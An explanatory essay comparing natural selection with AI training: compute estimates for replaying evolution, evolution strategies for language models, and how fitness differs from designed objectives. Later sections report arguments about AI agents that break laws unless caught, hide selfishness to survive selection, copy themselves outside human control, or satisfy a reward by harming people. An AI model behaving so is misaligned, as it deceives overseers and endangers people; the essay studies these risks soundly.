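Simulations of evolution have used very little computation. If all 60,000 agents in Bejjani and colleagues' largest world had lived for two million steps, with each agent's network doing about 50,000 arithmetic operations per step, the total would have been about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Estimates for the nervous systems of all the animals that have ever lived start at around 10⁴¹, 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Such totals are usually given in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does, and FLOPS is the number per second.

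### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin with the 10¹⁹ or so insects alive at any time. They give each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiply the resulting 10²⁴ neurons by ten to allow for all other animals. Before agriculture, fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, accounted for less than a ten-millionth of the total.

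They then suppose that a computer replays a billion years in one year. Each second of running time has to cover a billion seconds of life for 10²⁵ neurons, or 10³⁴ neuron-seconds. The required speed depends on how detailed the neuron model is. The last column shows the total computation, which is the speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
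|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic, with many compartments per neuron | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10⁴³ to 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10³⁴. 10³¹ would be right only if simulating a neuron took one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice.

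The correction doesn't change their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOPS would take about 100 years, and reaching 10³⁴ FLOPS about 121. Repeating evolution more slowly would require a less powerful computer but the same total number of operations.

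### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* while trying to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered several biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it takes to train such a system. One of these, the "evolution anchor", is the total computation done in animal brains since the first neurons.

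Cotra puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOPS. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. A worm is a plausible average because, by her figures, the world's nematodes do about 10²⁵ operations a second even today, while seven billion human brains do about 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of the period there were no humans.

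Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, once corrected, is within a factor of about three of Cotra's figure. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, since both depend on a very crude model of a neuron being good enough. If a simulation needed the electrical detail of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the total computation would be about a million times larger.

Repeating evolution would take much more computation than the largest AI training run that outsiders have estimated. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, still listed that run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A newer model may have used more without being listed, because companies often keep these figures secret. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative.

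Compared with Grok 4's total, Cotra's is therefore about 14 orders of magnitude larger, and those in the table are 15 to 25 orders larger. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ operations a second, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution.

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but the growth depends partly on companies spending more on each run, which they can't do indefinitely. Cotra assumed in her forecast that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. At that rate, with constant spending, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 119 years, and she expected prices to stop falling long before then, once they had dropped by a factor of about a million.

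### Ways to do it with less

Programmers don't have to repeat everything that evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that cells use to get energy. This doesn't lower the estimates above, though, because they already leave that work out. They count only neurons and start when neurons appeared.

Programmers could reduce the computation further by avoiding some of evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Programmers could instead select directly for reasoning, with tests that gradually become harder, and replace a whole life with a short test, as long as the test predicted ability well. Shulman and Bostrom think such measures could reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but say that for all anyone knows the number could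 be 5, 10 or 25. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would leave most of the gap in place, while 25 would close it even for the most detailed neuron models.

Cotra adds that natural populations are probably much larger than a search for intelligence needs, since their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. Suppose 10¹² animals at a time were enough instead of 10²¹, and each had to be tested for only a hundredth of its lifespan. That would cut the computation by 11 orders of magnitude and leave a gap of about three. But if evolution was slow because useful mutations were rare, the smaller population would need up to a billion times as many generations, and most of the reduction would disappear.

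Cotra's best evidence that AI could need far less computation than evolution used is what AI systems can already do. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than she estimates animal brains together perform in a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, she argues, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals with neurons. This is a strong argument against treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as the amount AI *needs*. It is weaker evidence about repeating evolution, because AlphaStar began by imitating human players and language models learn from human writing, so both use some results of evolution that a repeat would have to produce.

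### Bodies, worlds and luck

Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects attempts to estimate it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations for comparison. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for the whole period would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a detailed model of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

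However, this counts one world for all 10²¹ animals. The simulation must also compute each animal's body, what it senses, and what happens when it moves. If this took as much computation per animal as Minecraft takes for one player, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than Cotra's figure. A worm would surely need much less, but she estimates that its nervous system uses only 10⁴ FLOPS, so even a very simple body could easily need more computation than the brain that controls it.

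A blogger writing as Meandering Moose went further and estimated that simulating every atom of every organism would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low for a real molecular simulation, since it allows just one operation per atom per second. But evolving intelligence probably doesn't require such detail. An animal's decision about where to look for food doesn't depend on the position of each atom in a leaf. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

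Other estimates of the total start from energy. Ege Erdil used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and Landauer's principle, which gives the physical minimum of energy needed to erase one bit of information. After adjusting for inefficiency and for sunlight that plays no part in evolution, he estimated about 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of human brains and bodies instead of the physical limit, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

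These results depend heavily on how much sunlight powers nervous systems. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts, so if all the sunlight had powered equally efficient brains, they could have done about 2 × 10⁴⁷ operations. A total of 6 × 10⁴⁰ implies that only one part in three million of the sunlight did so. That fraction isn't absurd, because plants capture little of the light, animals eat only some of the plants, and nervous systems use a small part of what animals eat. But since the total depends on this fraction, the energy method doesn't determine it much more precisely than counting worms does.

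The computation required could be even greater if evolving intelligence takes luck. If intelligence evolves on only a few planets with life, a single replay of Earth's history would probably fail. If the chance of success were one in 10²⁰, starting again after every failure would take about 10²⁰ attempts and add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation. One long run would take much less computation if the difficulty came from hard steps, because the chance of completing *n* of them grows with the *n*th power of the time available, and a simulated planet could stay habitable indefinitely. The run would have to be about 2,200 times as long as a single replay with six hard steps (10^(20/6)), and about 4.6 million times as long with three.

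Erdil used similar reasoning and a model by Hanson, in which about one planet in 10²⁰ gives rise to a civilization that expands through space, to conclude that the correction is probably at most six orders of magnitude. It might also be zero. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have appeared within the past 10 million years, which is probably too short a period to contain a hard step. But a simulation would benefit from this only if it started with something like an ape's brain, and nobody knows how to supply one. If the unlikely event was the origin of life or of complex cells, a simulation that starts with neurons skips it and needs no correction for it.

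### Does the total say when AI will arrive?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should discard such anchors completely. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argues that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. More computing power could not have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3. The systems that match humans may be just as different from those of 2020, so we can learn little about how much computation they will need from how much evolution used. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who predicts when people will build spaceships by calculating when ocean liners will be as big as the moon.

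Shulman, among others, replied that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after they have enough computing power to use them, so the speed of progress still depends on hardware. Epoch AI similarly points out that many methods that succeeded after 2010 were decades old and became competitive only once computers were fast enough. Jennifer Lin, who also reviewed Cotra's report, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI may need a new paradigm but draws the opposite conclusion about timing, since she can imagine the breakthroughs taking much more than 30 years.

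Yudkowsky seems right that the evolution anchor can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. It is at best a loose upper limit on the computation needed, and a better method would need far less. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10 per cent, put 80 per cent on anchors that need less computation, and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are too low. At the low extreme, she estimated that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 32, and Grok 4's training has already used 500 times as many. The anchors span such a wide range that the forecast depends mostly on judgement.

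The rest of the forecast depended on trends that were also hard to predict. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that, according to a 2025 review by John Crox, Cotra underestimated how fast effective computation would grow each year. But the anchor, however uncertain, is still the right kind of number for judging whether enough computation is available to repeat evolution, which is a separate question from when AI will arrive.

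### Mutation and selection as a search method

Evolution can't have found human brains by trying genomes at random. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ trials are only enough to try every combination of about 133 yes-or-no differences, and the human genome holds some six billion bits. Selection must have built on partial solutions, so its speed depends on whether they are better than none.

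In his 2009 paper *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formally defined what evolution can achieve with limited resources. In his model, an organism is a rule that assigns a response to each situation, and one ideal rule always gives the best response. Mutation produces a limited number of variants in each generation, and selection keeps one that performs well on average over a limited number of experiences. A class of rules is evolvable if organisms can get close to the ideal rule while the numbers of generations, variants and experiences needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

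Some rules pass this test. Suppose all situations are equally common, and a berry is safe only if it is red, soft and growing in the shade. An organism that checks two of these conditions does better than an organism that checks only one, so selection can add them one at a time. Valiant proved that rules of this form are evolvable when all situations are equally common.

Parity rules are hard for selection to find. Suppose a berry has 20 yes-or-no features and is safe if an odd number of some particular group of them are present. An organism that checks every feature in the group except one is right only half the time, so selection can't favor it over one that guesses. There are about a million possible groups to try, and with 100 features there are about 10³⁰. But an individual that remembered a little over 20 of the 20-feature berries, and whether each was safe, could usually work out the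 group exactly with some algebra. Some problems that are hopeless for selection are therefore easy for an organism that can learn from individual examples.

Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) identifies a different kind of limit. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which populations climb toward peaks, where no single mutation would improve them further. Kaznatcheev showed that in some landscapes even the nearest peak can take too long for any population to reach in a realistic time, although nothing blocks the way. This differs from the usual explanation for a population's failure to reach the highest peak, which is that it got stuck on a lower one. The result follows from standard assumptions in the theory of computation and holds for a wide range of evolutionary processes.

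Neither result shows that human intelligence is too hard to evolve. Valiant's definition requires evolution to succeed for every rule in a class, while our ancestors needed to succeed only in the situations they met. Kaznatcheev's limit applies to reaching a fitness peak, and human brains need not be at one. His result helps the case for evolution in one respect, because a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving for a very long time. But we can't yet use these theories to estimate how many FLOP it would take to repeat evolution, because nobody knows which kind of fitness landscape led to human brains.

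### Evolving large language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method to adjust all the parameters (the stored numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of language models far larger than anything in artificial life. The models had between half a billion and eight billion parameters.

1. Make 30 variants of the model by adding small random changes to all its parameters.
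2. Give each variant the same tasks and score its answers with a reward that the researchers have chosen.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero.
4. Move the original model towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below, then repeat.

The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers into a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with two common forms of reinforcement learning and measured the percentage of problems that each model solved:

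| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

These results are surprising because researchers had expected that searching by random changes to billions of parameters would be hopelessly inefficient. Earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks about a thousand times smaller. The comparison also seems fair to reinforcement learning, since Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings for each model but used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout. However, the results come from a single arithmetic puzzle, which is a narrow test.

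*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that the method has since competed with reinforcement learning in other areas, including mathematical reasoning. It argues that evolution strategies improve coverage, the share of problems a model can solve when given several attempts. Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 per cent with one attempt, but with ten attempts the first solves 99.9 per cent of the problems and the second still solves 50 per cent.

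This is scored evolution, so it doesn't test whether reproduction alone produces intelligence. The variants don't compete for resources or have descendants, since all 30 contribute to a single new model and are then discarded. Most importantly, the models had already learned language and some arithmetic from human text, which is probably why 30 variants were enough. If the parameters had started out random, all 30 variants would almost certainly have scored zero on Countdown, leaving no differences in score to guide changes to the parameters.

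## How does biological fitness differ from a training objective that people design?

A training objective is a quantity that a designer picks, such as the share of arithmetic problems a model solves, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to improve it. Qiu and colleagues chose the reward for their language models, but nobody chose reproduction as the criterion for evolution. Most differences between fitness and a training objective make general intelligence easier to obtain by design, but a few make it harder.

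### No fixed score to climb

Suppose 100 mice live for a year on an island that grows enough seed for 100 young to survive. The mice belong to three variants, with 50, 30 and 20 members, and each mouse gets seed in proportion to how fast it can open the husks. At first every mouse opens 10 husks a minute. If they all opened 20, they would eat the same seed in half the time, 100 young would still survive, and the variants would still make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the population. Each variant would double its score on a test of husk opening, but its fitness relative to the others would not change.

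If the largest variant alone had doubled its speed, it would have opened 1,000 of every 1,500 husks, and its share of the population would have risen from 50 to 67 per cent in a generation. The skill therefore gives a variant a large advantage that disappears once its rivals have it too.

Fitness can also depend on how common a variant is. Suppose some mice steal seed, and thieves make up a share q of the population. For every 2 young that an honest mouse leaves, a thief leaves 3 − 4q. A thief therefore leaves 2.6 when one mouse in ten steals, but only 1 when half do. Selection holds thieves at a quarter of the population, where both kinds leave 2. If stealing takes some special cleverness, that cleverness also stops spreading once a quarter of the mice have it.

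A fixed score is easier to work with than one that depends on rivals, because it shows whether a model has improved and old abilities continue to count towards it. But a model that solves every problem on a test can't raise its score any further, while a mouse always has rivals. Developers can choose either kind of score, and OpenAI's researchers chose the competitive kind when they trained hiders and seekers against each other. On balance, then, this difference makes general intelligence easier to obtain by design than by natural selection.

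### Who settles the trade-offs

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, doubts that reproductive success can count as a reward. By mass, plants are the most successful organisms on Earth, with bacteria a distant second. Higher primates mostly bear one young at a time, which looks like a step backwards from having litters. Every improvement also has drawbacks. For example, a web-building spider would catch more prey with better eyes, but eyes use resources, and the spider can already feel its prey through the web. Glukhov concludes that evolution needs reproduction but does not have it as an objective, and that no single reward can resolve such trade-offs.

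He is right that evolution has no objective in the literal sense. But selection does resolve the trade-offs, because it depends on whether spiders with better eyes leave more descendants than spiders without them. Nobody has to measure eyesight and energy in the same units. This also holds for single births, since a mother who raises one young at a time can have more surviving descendants than one who bears many and loses most of them.

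Glukhov's objection works much better against designers, who do have to decide in advance how much each thing matters. Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot that develops perception, memory and language because it is rewarded for cleanliness. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximize cleanliness by getting rid of the pets, the children and their parents. Its designers must rule this out, and must reconsider the reward when the family gets a new pet. This makes general intelligence harder to obtain by design, because a more capable system has more ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

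### Who makes the environment

Organisms create many of their own problems. Beavers flood valleys, microbes added oxygen to the air, and every species feeds, shelters or hinders others. Glukhov describes organisms that explore new resources as continually creating and destroying opportunities for one another. New problems therefore arise without anyone planning them, though they don't necessarily reward intelligence.

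Developers choose the environment, so they can arrange problems in a useful order and repeat the rare ones. A mouse that lives for one year can learn almost nothing from a flood that comes once in 50 years, but a simulator can produce a thousand floods a day. However, developers must either think of the problems themselves or build a world that generates them, which the fitness-free simulations show is difficult. Choosing the environment therefore makes it easier to train known abilities but harder to be sure that a model can handle circumstances nobody foresaw.

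### Aim

Natural selection acts on whole animals. A mouse with an excellent memory leaves no descendants if it dies of an infection before it breeds, so most differences in the number of offspring may have nothing to do with brains.

Suppose memory is the only trait that affects survival in a population of mice, it is fully inherited, and the better half of each generation breeds. Average memory then rises by about 0.8 standard deviations in the next generation. Now suppose that 100 independent traits, from digestion to immunity, matter equally. Memory rises by only about 0.08 standard deviations, because the gain in each trait is divided by the square root of the number of traits. All 100 traits improve a little, which helps the mice, but their intelligence improves slowly.

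Selecting directly for a trait can be much faster than natural selection, as it was when researchers bred guppies for larger brains. Those guppies also had smaller guts, but an AI developer doesn't face that tradeoff, so being able to choose the training target clearly makes general intelligence easier to obtain. The target has to be broad, though, because a developer who trains a system only to play chess will get a chess player.

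### One number per lifetime

Selection reduces an animal's whole life to one number, its count of offspring. A count of zero doesn't show whether the cause was poor eyesight, poor memory or bad luck.

In contrast, the usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how to change every parameter of a model. For example, a model with two parameters, 0.5 and 0.2, might multiply its two inputs by them and add the results. For the inputs 1 and 2, it produces 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If the right answer is 1.5, the squared error is 0.36. By calculus, the squared error initially falls by 1.2 per unit increase in the first parameter and by 2.4 per unit increase in the second. Raising the parameters by a tenth of these amounts, to 0.62 and 0.44, makes the model produce 0.62 + 0.88 = 1.5.

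Large models need many small steps instead of one, but the algorithm does the same for billions of parameters after every batch of examples. A mutation changes the parameters in a random direction. With n parameters, a small random step is as likely to do harm as good, and its effect is typically about 1/√n of the effect of an equally long step in the best direction. With a billion parameters, that is about 1/32,000. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with 30 variants, which suggests that the disadvantage can be much smaller in practice, at least for models that have already learned a lot.

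Such detailed feedback makes almost any ability easier to train if people can measure the error at each step, as they can when a model predicts the next word of a text. But nobody knows the right answer at each step of a ten-year research project, so a developer might have to wait ten years for a single score. An animal's number of offspring is a crude measure, but it automatically includes the effects of choices the animal made years earlier.

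### How much selection can learn in a generation

If a couple has 16 offspring and two survive, one eighth of them survive selection, which is equivalent to three yes-or-no choices, or 3 bits of information, since 2³ = 8. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and argues that a mammal species, with fewer offspring per couple, can gain at most about 1 bit per generation. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to a 1995 paper, Worden (2022) restates a stricter limit, that the genetic information expressed in any one part of an organism can grow only at a rate set by the selection pressure on that part, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

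Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees 6 million years ago, which is 240,000 generations of 25 years. If selection added 1 bit per generation, everything it has added since then would fit into 30 kilobytes, about as much as 5,000 words of plain text. Selection also has to keep removing harmful copying errors just to prevent the genome from getting worse. Yudkowsky puts the rate of copying errors at about one per 100 million DNA bases, so a child, with some six billion bases, has about 60 new errors.

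The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that species can acquire information through selection much faster if they reproduce sexually. Suppose 10,000 genes each come in a good and a bad version, equally common at first. Individuals then have 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population breeds, the next generation averages about 5,040. Sex reshuffles the genes, so some offspring combine good versions from both parents, and plenty of variation remains for selection to act on. After about 250 generations, only the good versions are left. Each gene was a choice between two versions, or one bit, so the population has gained an average of 40 bits per generation, compared with about 1 bit without sex.

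Worden stands by his lower limit. MacKay's calculation assumes that each good version of a gene helps equally, whatever other genes the animal has. This may be roughly right for height but is less plausible for a brain circuit whose parts are useless separately. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that Worden ignores competition among sperm, which can change a species' genes without any animal dying or failing to breed. The true rate probably varies a lot with the trait and the kind of selection.

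The comparison with training holds whoever is right. Even at 40 bits per generation, 240,000 generations add up to only 1.2 megabytes. A model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, and a training run can set every parameter within months. Many of those bits may hold nothing useful, but there are more than ten thousand times as many of them.

The genetic change that turned an ape's brain into a human one was small, which is somewhat encouraging for designers because whatever made the difference may be fairly simple to write down. Finding it is harder, since there are 2^240,000 different files of 30 kilobytes.

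### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome also limits what animals can know at birth, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit per synapse, describing them all would take about 17,000 times as much data as the genome holds.

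Byrnes acknowledges that the number of synapses can overstate how much a brain stores, because 100 trillion of them in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. But adult brains aren't regular grids, and the genome also has to specify other organs, such as the liver. The genome can contain rules for growing a brain and for changing synapses with experience, but not most of what an adult knows, so evolution had to encode a brain that learns instead of finished knowledge. Short rules can still produce some finished abilities, which is how a newborn gazelle can run.

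Training has no such bottleneck, so a model can already know a vast number of facts when it is deployed. This makes it easier to produce a knowledgeable model, but possibly harder to produce one that learns well. Suppose a developer trains a model to read a biology textbook and then answer a quiz. The model can succeed by learning from the textbook or by already knowing biology. Humans are not born knowing biology, so they have to learn it. As Byrnes points out, the more a model knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. Developers can partly restore the pressure to learn by testing models on invented subjects, where stored facts don't help.

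### Which loop does training resemble?

People often compare training to evolution, because in both a slow outer loop shapes something that then acts by itself. Byrnes thinks learning during a lifetime is the better comparison. In his analogy, engineers correspond to evolution, the code they write to the genome, training to childhood, and the trained model to an adult.

He is arguing against a particular forecast, in which an automated search designs a general learner that its programmers don't understand, and this learner then works without further help from the search. He has three main reasons for doubting it:

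1. A person needs years to build up an understanding of the world. If an early artificial learner needs even a few months, the outer loop can complete only a few trials and gets perhaps dozens of bits from them. That is enough to adjust a few settings, but not to design a learner from scratch.
2. People invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves, just as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds without breeding aircraft.
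3. A learner that a search has hidden inside a neural network would run slowly. If it needs to sort a list, it has to do so by multiplying matrices, although the computer could sort the list far faster with ordinary code.

One commenter replies that evolutionary search has already discovered learning methods. In a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, a search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent learns from the differences between its successive predictions. Byrnes answers that the search chose only one formula, of at most 104 bits, in a program that people had otherwise written. The researchers had also made sure that the search could express methods they already knew. Byrnes's answer is good, and it fits the limits on information, since a slow outer loop could plausibly find 104 bits.

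Language models are a harder case for Byrnes. GPT-3 could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it without any change to its parameters, using a procedure that it learned during training and that nobody wrote. Byrnes accepts that this is learning of a sort but doubts that it can support an ever-growing body of knowledge, because people can't learn linear algebra without changing their synapses. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies that a model could write what it learns into an external memory. Since that exchange in 2021, developers have extended the text a model can consider at once from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million or more in some models. Learning without changes to the parameters therefore seems less limited than Byrnes expected.

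Byrnes seems right about knowledge. Training puts facts into parameters much as experience puts them into synapses, and evolution could not have done this at 1 bit or even 40 bits per generation. But a baby's brain starts with a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while a model's parameters start out random, so training also has to produce some of the ability to use knowledge. One reader of Byrnes's draft similarly compares the way training organizes a network into specialized regions with the way evolution organized the brain.

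Human abilities have grown much faster in the past few thousand years than human genes have changed. Some people compare training to evolution and expect a similar jump in AI once a model's own learning overtakes the training that produced it. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. Most of what an animal learned died with it, until culture allowed people to pass on what they knew. Training has no equivalent barrier, because a model keeps what it has learned from one step to the next.

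### Foresight

Engineers have two advantages over natural selection that make general intelligence easier to obtain by design. First, they can plan. Selection almost never finds a set of changes that are useful only together, such as the mutations that language may have required, but an engineer who understands why the changes work together can make them all at once. Second, engineers can copy a good idea from a rival company, whereas a mammal inherits almost all its genes from two parents.

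People can use their foresight only if they are free to act on it, though. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will often take this freedom away. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions: the systems differ, new versions resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and code, and some versions spread more than others. Web browsers have already evolved this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft built its successor on the technology behind Chrome.

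Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes earn more. The first company must then relax its rule or lose business. It can remove bad behaviour from its own agents, but not from its competitor's. If developers have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, Hendrycks sees little point in calling the process artificial selection. Anyone who thinks this pressure will be negligible has to argue that there will be few different AI systems, and that they will change slowly and face little competition.

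Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human being. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because even a power loom nearly meets it.

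### Wolves or dogs

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and a dog that attacks people usually has none, and as a result many breeds have become meek. Selfishness evolves so often in the wild because an animal that protects itself and gathers resources nearly always leaves more descendants. When people choose which animals breed, the result depends on what those people want. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions: he shows that AI systems will undergo selection in the broad sense, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

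The paper *The Selfish Machine* does not claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armies may want lethal machines. In a popular essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) adds that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct from farm animals, which still struggle at slaughter. But breeders started with wild animals that already had this instinct, while AI developers do not start with a system that has it.

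Hendrycks replies that an AI system that understands how people select it could hide its selfishness and so survive the selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so selection for hiding doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. This is correct, but the system would still be dangerous if its selfishness had some other source.

The two sides also disagree about markets. Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Nuclear power has also become safer. They admit that AI has many more uses and that its developers understand it less well. But breeders also worked without understanding heredity, and they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

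Domestication seems the better model as long as people control which systems get copied. But the airline example favours this model, because airline customers are themselves at risk in a crash. A company whose agent breaks the law unnoticed may profit while strangers bear the harm, and domestication doesn't prevent this, since the agent does what its owner wants. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where buyers don't suffer from the harm or can't see it. Both sides agree that systems which copied themselves and competed without human control could be very dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", though they think that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

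On either view, competition rewards developers for making systems more capable, and more general if customers want many kinds of work done. This makes design more likely to produce general intelligence, but gives each developer less control over the other traits that come with it.

| Difference | Natural selection | Training that people design | Effect on obtaining general intelligence by design |
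|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | Offspring compared with rivals' | Fixed or relative score | Easier, though fixed scores run out |
| Trade-offs | Numbers of descendants settle them | Designers must set the weights | Harder |
| Environment | Organisms create much of it | Developers choose it | Easier for known problems, harder for unforeseen ones |
| Aim | Acts on the whole organism | Acts on chosen abilities | Easier |
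| Feedback | One count per lifetime | An error signal for every parameter at every step | Easier, except where only distant results matter |
| Storage | Genome of under a gigabyte | Many gigabytes of parameters | Easier to store knowledge, perhaps harder to get a good learner |
| Foresight | None | People can plan and copy | Easier, though competition limits their choices |

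## Would any sufficiently demanding objective produce general intelligence?

Reproduction may be only one of many objectives that can produce general intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. They treat reproductive success as one possible reward and expect that many others would also produce general intelligence if the environment is rich enough.

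Silver and colleagues' best-known example is an agent that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a few, it has to tell pebbles from other stones and pick them up. To collect a great many, it would help to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to join in, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually run a company. The need for these abilities comes from how the world works rather than from the reward itself, and the agent would need many of them if it were rewarded for acorns instead. Silver and colleagues therefore suggest that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal".

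How much intelligence it takes to collect pebbles well also depends on how heavily the objective discounts future pebbles. Suppose the agent can collect 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend a year building a quarry and collect nothing until it is finished. If a pebble loses 1 per cent of its value for every day the agent has to wait for it, the quarry is worth building only if it then yields more than about 3,900 pebbles a day, so the agent has little reason to learn engineering. If a pebble loses only 0.1 per cent a day, a yield of about 144 pebbles a day is enough.

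What an objective produces also depends on the agent's body and brain. A crab rewarded for collecting pebbles could not run a company to get more of them, however large the reward, so the best it can do is pick up the nearest ones. Bacteria reproduce very successfully without any of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for agents that already have the means to benefit from more intelligence.

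### The best behaviour and the behaviour a learner finds

Silver and colleagues' hypothesis implies that whatever behaviour earns the most reward in a rich world will include abilities such as perception, memory and social skill. They separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error will find such behaviour in practice. They offer no guarantee of how much experience this takes, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

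The second claim could be false even if the first is true. Suppose an agent must take 20 correct actions in a row, with ten options each time, to get its first pebble from a quarry. An agent acting at random would need about 10²⁰ attempts, even if quarrying is by far the best way to collect pebbles. Natural selection faces the same problem with parity rules, because partial solutions don't help.

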